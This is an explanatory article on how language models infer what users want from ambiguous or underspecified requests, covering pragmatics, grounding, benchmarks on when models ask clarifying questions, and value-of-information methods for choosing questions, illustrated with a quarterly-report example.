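# Clarifying questions and user feedback as ways for language models to infer what users want

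## Why does a request not settle what the user wants?

The intent behind a request is the outcome the user wants, including anything the request doesn't mention. Intent inference is the task of working out that intent when the user makes a request to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Language models underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which carry out a task through many actions, such as editing files or calling other software. A model can guess what the user wants, or it can ask a clarifying question before or during the work. It can also learn from feedback, which is anything the user supplies that bears on whether the model understood, such as an answer, a correction, an edit, a rating or an example.

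The prompt is the text a model receives before it writes a reply. It consists of the user's message, the conversation so far, and any instructions or documents that the developers or the user have added. A turn is one message from either the user or the model.

Suppose an employee of a retail company asks an assistant for "the quarterly report" without saying whether they mean fiscal or calendar quarters. The company's fiscal year begins in February, so its third quarter runs from August to October, while the calendar third quarter runs from July to September. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent in this position that spends 30 actions building the wrong table before it discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters. One question at the second step could have prevented this.

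### Ambiguous, underspecified and mistaken requests

The employee's request is ambiguous because its wording allows two readings, each of which leads to a complete report. An underspecified request omits information that the model needs to produce the outcome the user wants, such as "Send the report" with no recipient. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose *LHAW* method removes information from well-specified tasks to see how agents cope, say that an ambiguous request has several valid answers, whereas an underspecified one is unsolvable until the agent gets the missing information. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses a broader test, under which a request is underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine a single course of action. By that test, the employee's request is not underspecified if the company's fiscal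 year begins in January, or if the assistant already has the accounting calendar in its prompt.

A request can be both ambiguous and incomplete, and it is not obvious which defect does more harm. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, made ambiguous and incomplete versions of the same 48 tasks. One task originally asked for a precise line count of a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the incomplete version identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce. Agents succeeded less often with missing information than with ambiguous information. Pu and colleagues, however, found vague wording particularly likely to mislead agents. A phrase such as "the file" often led them to a confident wrong assumption, whereas an obvious gap might have prompted a question. The two findings are compatible because nobody replied to the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, so an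 agent that rightly stopped to ask left its task undone. Huang and colleagues estimated that replies would have been more valuable for missing goals than for ambiguous ones.

A clear request can also rest on the user's mistaken view of the task. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe a programmer who sees an error about a missing software package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling changes nothing. The agent has to check the facts, because the programmer would confirm the request if asked what it meant. In a sample of real coding conversations, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agent recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes omissions as well as errors, so it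 doesn't measure how often users hold false beliefs.

An agent is less likely to act on a user's false belief if the user states it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested requests such as one to delete a folder whose record showed one item. The 27 agents in the main comparison went ahead in 67% of runs when the user only made the request, but in 28% when the user also claimed, falsely, that the folder was empty, apparently because the claim gave them something to check. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study never acted on a false claim.

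A user may make a request before deciding what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a manager asks a colleague to "look into" a client's account. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this is not what was needed but cannot explain what was, and settles on a short summary for a meeting only two exchanges later. The manager could not have worded the first request better, because they had not yet decided what to ask for.

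### What goes missing

After studying where agents went wrong on 33 workplace tasks, Pu and colleagues sorted missing information into four kinds.

- Goal: the deliverable or the standard of success is open. The employee might want slides for the board or a spreadsheet for the auditors.
- Input: the source is open. The company may keep both provisional and final sales figures.
- Constraint: a rule, limit or threshold is open. A request to list the top customers leaves "top" to be revenue or number of orders.
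- Background context: the model lacks knowledge of the field or the workplace, such as what people in this company mean by "quarter".

The question of whether dates are fiscal or calendar fits best under background context, though it could also count as a missing constraint on dates. The categories overlap, and Huang and colleagues use three kinds, treating inputs as part of context.

Different kinds of unclear requests lead to different failures. In *AM-Bench*, an unclear goal lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 57 percentage points. Unclear context mainly made agents do more work. They processed far more text, plausibly because they were searching for the right source. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2 points but lowered compliance with the user's rules by 73 points. This last result is the worrying one for users, who receive finished work and may see no sign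 that the agent broke a rule.

Not every omission deserves attention. To choose which pieces to remove from a task, Pu and colleagues had a language model score each piece on two scales from 0 to 1. Criticality is whether the task would fail without it, and guessability is whether an agent could infer it. They then ranked the pieces by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

In the retail company example, the kind of quarter the user means has a criticality of 1, because a report covering the wrong months is spoiled. If its guessability for an outsider is 0.5, its priority is 0.5. If last quarter's report is in the same folder, guessability rises to 1 and priority drops to 0, so the omission is harmless.

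A request can leave out something the user wants and still seem complete. If someone wants to find all users between 18 and 34 but omits the age range, the request becomes one to find all users, which makes sense but isn't what they meant. Pu and colleagues reasonably filtered such cases out of their benchmark because the shortened request is a valid new task, but real users can still make such requests.

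### Why people leave things out

Much of this omission is sensible when people talk to each other. In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) use information theory to argue that any efficient communication system will be ambiguous if context is informative about meaning, because spelling out what the context already supplies wastes effort.

The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) described how listeners infer what speakers leave unsaid. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers fit their contributions to the accepted purpose of the exchange. Under his maxim of Quantity, they should give as much information as that purpose requires and no more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who mentions being low on gas and hears that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the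 station is open, although nobody said so. The inference works because both people know they share a goal. In the retailer's finance department, "the quarterly report" follows the maxim of Quantity, since a colleague would learn nothing new from the word "fiscal".

*Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on defective requests, uses Grice's maxims to classify the faults. Missing details violate Quantity, unclear wording violates Manner, false premises violate Quality (the maxim of truthfulness), and a goal the listener cannot recover violates Relation (relevance). But these are faults only to a listener who lacks the context, and colleagues who share it would find nothing wrong with the same sentence.

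Grice's account explains how a listener fills a gap, but it explains less about what happens when the listener fills it wrongly. The standard source on that is *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991). Grounding is the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. What they establish becomes part of their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they take each other to share. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On this view, asking the question took both of them, because Alan's sentence alone was not enough.

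Clark and Brennan add that people try to minimise their joint effort. It often takes less effort overall to say something rough and let the listener query it than to plan a perfect sentence. Speakers are also short of time, and sometimes do not know enough about the listener to do better. Rough requests are tolerable because listeners frequently prompt speakers to fix what they said. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* reports 2,053 such prompts in 48.5 hours of conversation in several languages, or one every 1.4 minutes.

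### What a model lacks

When a colleague looks puzzled at "the quarterly report", the speaker can add a word before finishing the sentence. Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect grounding, the process of establishing mutual understanding, and typed chat with a model has only some of them. The turns stay in order, both sides can reread the record, and the user can revise a message before sending it. But the two sides share no physical surroundings, can't see or hear each other, and can't react while the other is still composing. Clark and Brennan expected people to do more within each turn when changing speakers takes more effort. Chat assistants do this to excess. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that 45% of assistant turns in logs of real conversations supplied more than the user had asked for, while users were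 correcting misunderstandings in 18% of theirs.

The medium is only part of the explanation. Developers train conversational models primarily to follow instructions, as Shaikh and colleagues point out, and such models tend to guess the user's intent and proceed. A model's "I understand" is also weaker evidence of understanding than Barbara's answer was for Alan. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that a model can produce the outward signs of grounding just by repeating the user's words, without any shared plan or goal.

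An agent can find some of the missing context itself, though. If it has access to the company's files, it could open the accounting calendar. Zhao and colleagues propose that the agent should look up the answer when it can do so without changing anything, and ask the user otherwise.

### Deciding, asking and using the answer

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) splits the problem into three steps. In its example, a user asks "Who won the US Open?" The model first decides whether to ask for clarification, then chooses a question ("Which event?"), and finally uses the answer ("Women's singles") to reply with Coco Gauff, where it might otherwise have named Novak Djokovic.

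In the first step, the model has to judge whether an ambiguity is worth asking about. Someone "from Boston" could be from Boston, Georgia, but almost never is, so asking would only annoy them. The model also has to distinguish uncertainty about the user's intent from its own ignorance. If it doesn't know who won the women's singles, asking the user about the event won't help. The third step can fail even when the first two go well. When Zhang and Choi gave models ready-made questions and answers, GPT-3, now a very old model, improved from 52% to 62% correct on a set of everyday questions, but a small Llama 2 model got worse at choosing the right translation of an ambiguous sentence, falling from 50% to 43%.

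Experiments on these steps often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, to answer the questions. The simulator in *LHAW* receives the original task and the deleted pieces, and answers only questions about those pieces.

### Where feedback takes effect

A user's answer helps in the conversation where the user gives it. For feedback to last longer, a system needs memory or training. Memory is stored notes that the system adds to later prompts. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Preference training is fine-tuning on judgements about which of two replies is better, so that the model produces more replies like the better one.

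| Feedback | In the quarterly-report case | In this conversation | In later prompts, through memory | In the weights, through training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Fiscal", in reply to a question | Settles the open point | A note that this user's quarters are fiscal | A sample dialogue in which asking paid off |
| Correction | "No, I meant fiscal quarters" | The model redoes the table | The same note, if the point is general | Evidence that the first reply was wrong |
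| Edit | The user replaces July's figures with October's | Helps only if the model sees the changed file | A rule inferred from the change | The edited version as the better of two |
| Rating | A thumbs-down | Signals a failure but not its cause | Little use without a reason | Raw material for preference training |
| Example | Last quarter's report, attached | A pattern to copy | A stored template | A sample output for fine-tuning |
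| Standing instruction | "Always use fiscal quarters" | Applies from the next reply | Its main route: a rule in every later prompt | Rarely worthwhile for one user's rule |

An assistant with memory can lose track of who decided what when it writes notes from a conversation, when it retrieves some of them weeks later, and when it acts on them. If it once suggested calendar quarters and heard nothing back, it may later treat its own suggestion as the employee's rule. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built pairs of histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one history and moves on without responding in the other. When the occasion came up again, the assistant should have acted on the arrangement if the user had accepted it, and asked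 if not. No combination of model and memory system that they tested got both histories right in more than 23% of pairs.

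## Do language models ask when a request is unclear?

Language models mostly don't ask, unless invited to in the prompt. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

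Su and Cardie had ten language models answer the questions, then had another model sort the replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions. Seven models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and none answered fewer than 85%. The models asked for clarification in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Yet when asked in a separate test whether each question was ambiguous, eight of the ten recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones.

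### How much do the models know?

Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguous questions but don't show it. This ability is weaker than it sounds, because many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would identify 100% of the ambiguous ones, even if it couldn't distinguish them from clear ones. A fairer measure is how much more often a model applies the label to ambiguous questions than to clear ones.

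| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Difference | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% |

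The difference averages 12 points across all ten models. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones, so its requests are not evidence that it had noticed a problem.

Some of the false alarms may be reasonable. AmbigQA counts a question as clear if a set of Wikipedia passages supports only one interpretation, and the models didn't have those passages in this version of the test. When Su and Cardie supplied them, the average difference rose to 21 points, and it rose for nine of the ten models. But the models asked less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions halved to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 0.3%. Worse judgement doesn't explain the drop, since the average difference had grown. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question has an answer.

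The models also identified different ambiguities than people did. They readily pointed out when several people shared a name, but they often missed questions of scope, such as whether "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" should be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle.

A model may also fail to ask because it has learned only one of the possible answers. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example of "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned about only one of the films has no second reading to ask about. To find out which answers a model has learned, Tang and colleagues ask it to list every plausible answer, write a version of the question that fits only that answer, and then answer the new version. They keep an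 answer if the model reliably gives it again. Larger models had learned more of the valid answers, but even the best fell well short of the full set. Missing knowledge therefore probably explains some of the cases in Su and Cardie's test where models did not ask.

The test has two further weaknesses. It told the models to answer the questions directly, which discourages asking. And the models date from 2023 to 2025. (One appendix lists Claude 4.5 models where the main text says 3.5, so it isn't certain which ones produced the Claude figures.)

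### Newer models

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on newer models. It gave AmbigQA questions to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without mentioning ambiguity. It turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading of each question. In each conversation, a simulator played a user who meant that reading and supplied the missing detail whenever the model's answer did not fit it.

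Both models tended to answer straight away, making 0.88 and 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation respectively. Only 30.5% and 31.8% of their conversations were free of wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. A model that never asked, and always answered the same reading of a given question, would do about as well, since it would be right in 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations, or 31%.

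Simply telling a model to ask doesn't fix this. When Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions fell to 0.28 per conversation. But it repeated itself almost twice per conversation, the conversations more than doubled in length, and the share of clean conversations dropped to 25%. A more detailed instruction, which Dutta and colleagues wrote after an automated review of 600 conversations for recurring mistakes, raised that share to 39%.

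Models show the same tendency with programming requests. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions about ambiguous requirements than the task needed. Letting models reason at length before replying could improve their code but didn't make them ask more questions.

Newer models do not always ask more often than older ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on a task in which a partner tells the model which piece to place. When the pieces were presented as text, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8%, and GPT-5.5 in 8.8%.

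OpenAI has since claimed an improvement. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, it says Astra uses context to fill routine gaps and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI published examples but no figure for how often Astra asks questions, so the post is better evidence of the company's aim than of that frequency.

### When the prompt offers a choice

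Models behave very differently when the prompt presents asking as an option. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) told ten models to decide at each turn whether to answer or ask, and to begin every reply by stating which they had chosen. GPT-4.1 asked a question about 78% of the ambiguous opening requests. In Su and Cardie's test, the same model asked about only 0.3%. Differences between the two sets of requests may explain some of the gap, but the prompt probably accounts for much of it.

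The benchmark has 1,020 opening requests, such as "Can you plan a 3-day trip for me?" The assistant asks a question, and a simulated user gives a precise, vague, irrelevant, contradictory or false reply, or declines to say more. These six continuations of each request make 6,120 dialogues. In the trip example, the contradictory user asks for a cheap trip and then a fancy one, and the user with false beliefs wants to stay in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower. Luo and colleagues count it as correct to answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and to ask again after the other four.

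They describe the overall result as a bias towards asking too little. That fits the smallest Qwen model, which answered after 63% of vague replies, but not the stronger models. These handled vague and contradictory users well but kept questioning the helpful ones. After a precise reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 37% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 49%. When the user refused to say more, Gemini answered only 15% of the time. Some of these extra questions may have been sensible, since the scoring counts one precise reply as enough to answer the request. For example, a user who names the city, dates and budget for a trip still hasn't said where they are travelling from.

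Luo and colleagues also report that performance gets worse as dialogues get longer. GPT-4.1's score falls from 78% at the first turn to 57% at the second and 56% at the third, and the small Qwen model's falls from 87% to 51% to 21%. Much of this decline seems to come from the scoring method. The score appears to count a dialogue as correct only if the model has chosen correctly at every turn so far, so it falls with length even when the model's judgement doesn't change. GPT-4.1 made the right choice 78% of the time at the first turn and 72% of the time after the user's reply. Multiplying these rates gives about 56%, close to its second-turn score, and the same calculation comes within about a point of the reported score for all ten models.

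When each turn is scored separately, accuracy does not consistently fall from the first turn to the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 75% of the time both at the opening and after the user's reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89% to 72%, while a small Llama model rose from 53% to 71%. The models differ widely on the third turn, which includes only the four kinds of user whose replies leave the request unclear. If the scores accumulate across turns, Gemini kept asking these users through all three turns in 80% of dialogues, compared with 21% for the small Qwen model.

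### Why would a model prefer to answer?

A common explanation is that developers trained chat models on ratings of single replies. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) gave this explanation in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, raters usually don't see the conversation that would have followed the reply they are judging.

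Herlihy and colleagues put the problem in terms of utility, or how useful something is to the user. Training of this kind looks for the behaviour that maximises the expected value of

U(θ, q, a),

where θ is the user's goal, q is the request and a is a single reply. What matters to the user is the utility of the whole conversation. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and a correct answer is worth 1. A guess is worth 0.5 on average. A clarifying question is worth 0 as a reply, because it answers nothing, but it leads to an answer worth 1 on the next turn. Someone rating single replies prefers the guess, even though most users would be better off with the question, provided that answering it costs them less than 0.5.

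Raters also don't know what the user wanted, and they may favour a long reply that covers every possibility because they don't have to rely on it.

Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public set of chatbot conversations, and found that more than 23% lacked something important. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly. They then simulated users who wanted films that met up to four conditions. When the request revealed at most one of the conditions, asking first led to better recommendations than answering at once. The simulated users always answered truthfully, so the test favoured asking.

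None of this tests whether training rewards are the cause. Su and Cardie also attribute the behavior to training rewards without testing it. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on ratings of single replies and the other on ratings of whole conversations, and compare how often they ask clarifying questions. The effect of the prompt in *ClarifyMT-Bench* is what the explanation predicts, because it suggests that models can ask but don't do so by default. But the same effect could occur if models take a bare question as a sign that the user expects an answer.

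### Covering several readings in one reply

Answering an ambiguous question without asking for clarification is sometimes reasonable. If a user asks "Who won the US Open?", a model can name both the women's and the men's singles champions in one sentence, which most users would find quicker than being asked which event they meant. A model can also give its best guess and label it, for example by saying that it assumed the user meant fiscal quarters. Su and Cardie's categories don't distinguish such replies from unlabeled guesses, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the direct answers were good.

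Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, argue that models should respond to ambiguous requests by listing the possible interpretations. They trained a small Qwen model to give up to five, each with its own answer. Given "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. The training rewarded the model for covering the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for leaving out spurious answers to clear ones.

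On questions about a passage of text, the model's replies scored 83.0 for similarity to the reference answers, against 75.1 for a system trained to ask clarifying questions. The two systems started from different base models, so the difference in strategy may not explain the whole gap. The model also lists wrong answers to clear requests. Only 41% of the answers it listed for clear questions about a passage were correct, compared with 75% for clear database queries. Saparina and Lapata argue that listing extra readings is safer than silently guessing wrong, but accept that asking may be better when a request has more than five readings.

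Lists and labelled assumptions help least when a request lacks important details. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. GPT-5.4, as one of these agents, asked for clarification in only 13–18% of cases even when the question had lost all its important details. In three of four comparisons across the study's three agents, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Stating an assumption didn't prevent the loss of quality, but this doesn't show that it did harm, since agents may state assumptions mainly when the gap is serious.

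One of the questions was how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap prey. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name with "a fungus", the agent said it would cover two possible interpretations, though it could simply have asked which fungus was meant. It wrote about other net-trapping fungi and about structures in mushrooms, and the report's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

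## When is a question worth asking, and which one?

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve what the model does next by more than it costs the user to give it. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has had a measure for this since the 1960s, called the value of information. It is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as

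VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers y.

Here q is the question and b is the model's current belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible intent. V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under that belief, and b_y is the belief after the answer y. The model should ask if VoI(q) is greater than the burden of asking, which includes the user's time and patience.

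### The quarterly report in numbers

Suppose the assistant gives fiscal quarters a probability of 0.7 and calendar quarters 0.3. The right report is worth 10 to the employee, and the wrong one is worth −5 because the employee might present the wrong figures. Delivering the fiscal report now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, while delivering the calendar report has an expected value of −0.5. If the employee's answer is sure to be right, asking first raises the expected value to 10, so the question is worth 10 − 5.5 = 4.5.

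People sometimes misread a question or answer carelessly. If the answer is right only 90% of the time, following it yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, and the question is worth 3.0. At 70%, the question is worth nothing, because even an answer of "calendar" would only make the two readings equally likely, so no answer would give the assistant a reason to change its plan.

Now suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the employee prefers blue or green charts, and thinks each equally likely. A correct report is worth 10 in the preferred colour and 9 in the other. Guessing yields 9.5 on average, so asking is worth only 0.5. But the assistant is more uncertain about the colour than about the quarters. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for two equally likely options and falls towards 0 as one becomes more certain. For a 70/30 split it is 0.88 bits.

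| Question | Value of acting now | Value after the answer | Value of the question | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal or calendar, answer always right | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.88 bits |
| Fiscal or calendar, answer right 90% of the time | 5.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 0.46 bits |
| Blue or green charts, answer always right | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to what to ask. If the answer is always right, the value of each question is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is, which gives 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 for the quarters and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the colour. For the same reason, no single confidence threshold works for every decision. If being asked a question is a loss of 1 for the employee, the assistant should ask about the quarters unless it is more than 93% sure, and should never ask about the colour.

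The value of a question also depends on what else the assistant could do. A report with both sets of figures might be worth 8 whichever quarters the employee meant, so the question would be worth only 2. For an agent, a question loses value as the agent finishes work that the answer could have redirected.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer can change what the agent is authorised to do as well as what it believes. For example, an agent that knows which report to send may still have good reason to ask before sending it outside the company, because a yes gives it permission.

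### Two early versions

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied expected utility to this kind of decision in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The expected utility of each option is

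p × (its utility if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (its utility if the user doesn't).

Plotted against p, the expected utility of each option is a straight line, and the program should choose the option whose line is highest at the current p. Asking is typically best at intermediate values, because it annoys the user less than an unwanted appointment but is slower than simply making a wanted one. In an invented example, doing nothing is worth 1 to a user who wants no help and 0 to one who does, while acting is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. If asking is worth 0.7 and 0.8 to these two users, LookOut should ask when p is between about 0.27 and 0.78. These thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted appointment is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in other work, so LookOut should then be surer before it acts.

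Horvitz assigned a utility directly to asking, rather than calculating it from the possible answers. That is enough to decide whether to ask one fixed question, but not to choose between questions. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) addresses that choice using posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In its example, someone wants help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have is useful, while knowing the make of their wifi card wouldn't help solve the problem. Asking whether they have one particular version is also a poor choice, because a "no" rules out only that version.

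Rao and Daumé scored each question by how much more complete the possible answers would make the post, weighting each answer by its probability. They trained neural networks to estimate the probabilities and the gains in completeness from about 77,000 posts, each with a question and its reply. For 500 other posts, pairs of experts picked the best of ten candidate questions. The model's first choice matched at least one expert's pick 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that didn't weigh possible answers and 17.5% for a random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the question originally asked from the candidates, the neural networks' results no longer differed significantly. The experts seldom agreed on the best question but agreed much more often on which ones were acceptable, so there may often be no single best question.

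The score also leaves out the value of acting now, so although it can rank questions, it can't show when none of them is worth asking.

### Estimating the chance of a misunderstanding

To calculate the value of a question, a language model needs to estimate how likely each intent is, how the user would reply, and how good each action would be. Some methods instead estimate only how unclear the request is.

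The simplest way to tell whether a question is ambiguous is to ask the model. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) showed GPT-3 a few questions labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by a new one, and measured the probability that it would label the new one ambiguous. One test question was "Where in England was she born?", with nothing to indicate who "she" was. If GPT-3 classed a question as ambiguous, CLAM added a sentence saying the model had to ask a clarifying question, and GPT-3 then wrote the question. Just telling the model to ask when a question was ambiguous rarely got it to do so.

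Kuhn and colleagues discouraged needless questions by giving the model 0.8 points instead of 1 if it asked about a clear question and then answered correctly. They call that figure arbitrary, and report that their results hold for a range of penalties. But the classification itself ignores the stakes, so a request with two readings gets the same label whether the wrong one would ruin the report or only change a chart's colour.

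Zhang and Choi measure how spread out the possible intents behind a request are. In their method, INTENT-SIM, the model writes a clarifying question and then answers it ten times as the user. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy across the groups. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk", 60% of the simulated users meant part of a car and 40% meant a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives 0.72 bits.

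Zhang and Choi tested the scores by letting a system ask about only 10% of requests. Choosing requests at random would get about 10% of the improvement available from asking about all of them. INTENT-SIM got between 6% and 24% across six combinations of model and task, beating random choice in five. On another measure of how well the scores identified requests that asking would improve, where 0.5 is chance, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. The signal was weak, but the tests used GPT-3 and small Llama 2 models, so the results are little evidence about current models.

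### One algorithm, step by step

Dong and colleagues' method estimates all three quantities. In the quarterly-report case it would go as follows, if each question costs the employee 1.

1. The model lists the possible intents and gives each a probability. It gives fiscal quarters 0.7, calendar quarters 0.3, and each chart colour 0.5.
2. It writes a small set of questions with fixed answers, such as "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" and "Blue or green charts?"
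3. It works out the value of acting now. The uncertain quarters bring this to 5.5, and the uncertain colour takes off another 0.5, leaving 5.0.
4. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is. It then adds the question and one answer to the conversation, estimates the probabilities of the intents again, and finds the best action. After doing this for every answer, it takes the average. The question about quarters leads to 9.5 and the one about colour to 5.5.
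5. It subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. The question about quarters has a net value of 9.5 − 5.0 − 1 = 3.5, and the one about colour has −0.5.
6. It asks the question with the highest net value, if that is above zero, and updates its probabilities with the real answer.
7. It repeats the process. Acting is now worth 9.5, and asking about colour would still cost more than it gained, so the model writes the report.

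A system that went by uncertainty alone would have asked about the colour first.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The main alternative was to ask questions until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The new method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning. However, the experimenters set the stakes, valuing a correct diagnosis at 10 and a correctly guessed animal at 1. An office assistant would have to estimate for itself how bad a wrong report would be. Developers can instead train a model on the same objective, so that it doesn't have to simulate answers before every reply.

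### Choosing the most informative question

Many systems leave utility out and choose the question that should reduce uncertainty the most. The expected information gain of a question is

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y | q) · H(b_y),

where H is entropy. It has the same structure as the value of information, with uncertainty in the place of utility. Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics this comes from, treats each question as an experiment and updates the probabilities after each result.

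Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, apply it to requests for computer programs. The model writes several programs that fit the request and several possible questions, then asks the question that divides the programs most evenly. With eight equally likely programs, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single program from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. Asking the user to pick from all eight would give 3 bits, but the user would have to read eight programs, so Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with few possible answers.

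They treat all the candidates as equally likely, since the model's preferences may not match the user's. This protects against a biased model, but it also discards good evidence. In the report example, it would replace 70/30 with 50/50 and raise the apparent value of the question from 4.5 to 7.5. They also subtract a penalty for the effort of asking from the information gain. But information gain is measured in bits, and how many bits justify a given effort depends on the stakes, which information gain ignores.

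An even split is not enough if people's answers would be hard to predict even when the model knew what they wanted. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) illustrates this with 20 Questions, where the model has to guess a famous person. "Is this person European?" and a question about whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal both have uncertain answers. But someone who knows who the person is can usually answer the first, and would still be guessing at the second. *BED-LLM* therefore uses an equivalent form of the formula, which subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew who the person was. In the paper's example, the question about Europe scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, and the one about metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits.

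With GPT-4o asking the questions, BED-LLM identified 86% of celebrities, compared with 63% for a method that split the candidates evenly and 45% when GPT-4o chose its own questions. After every answer, BED-LLM discards candidates that conflict with any answer so far, and much of the gain came from this step. Without it, the success rate fell to 52%.

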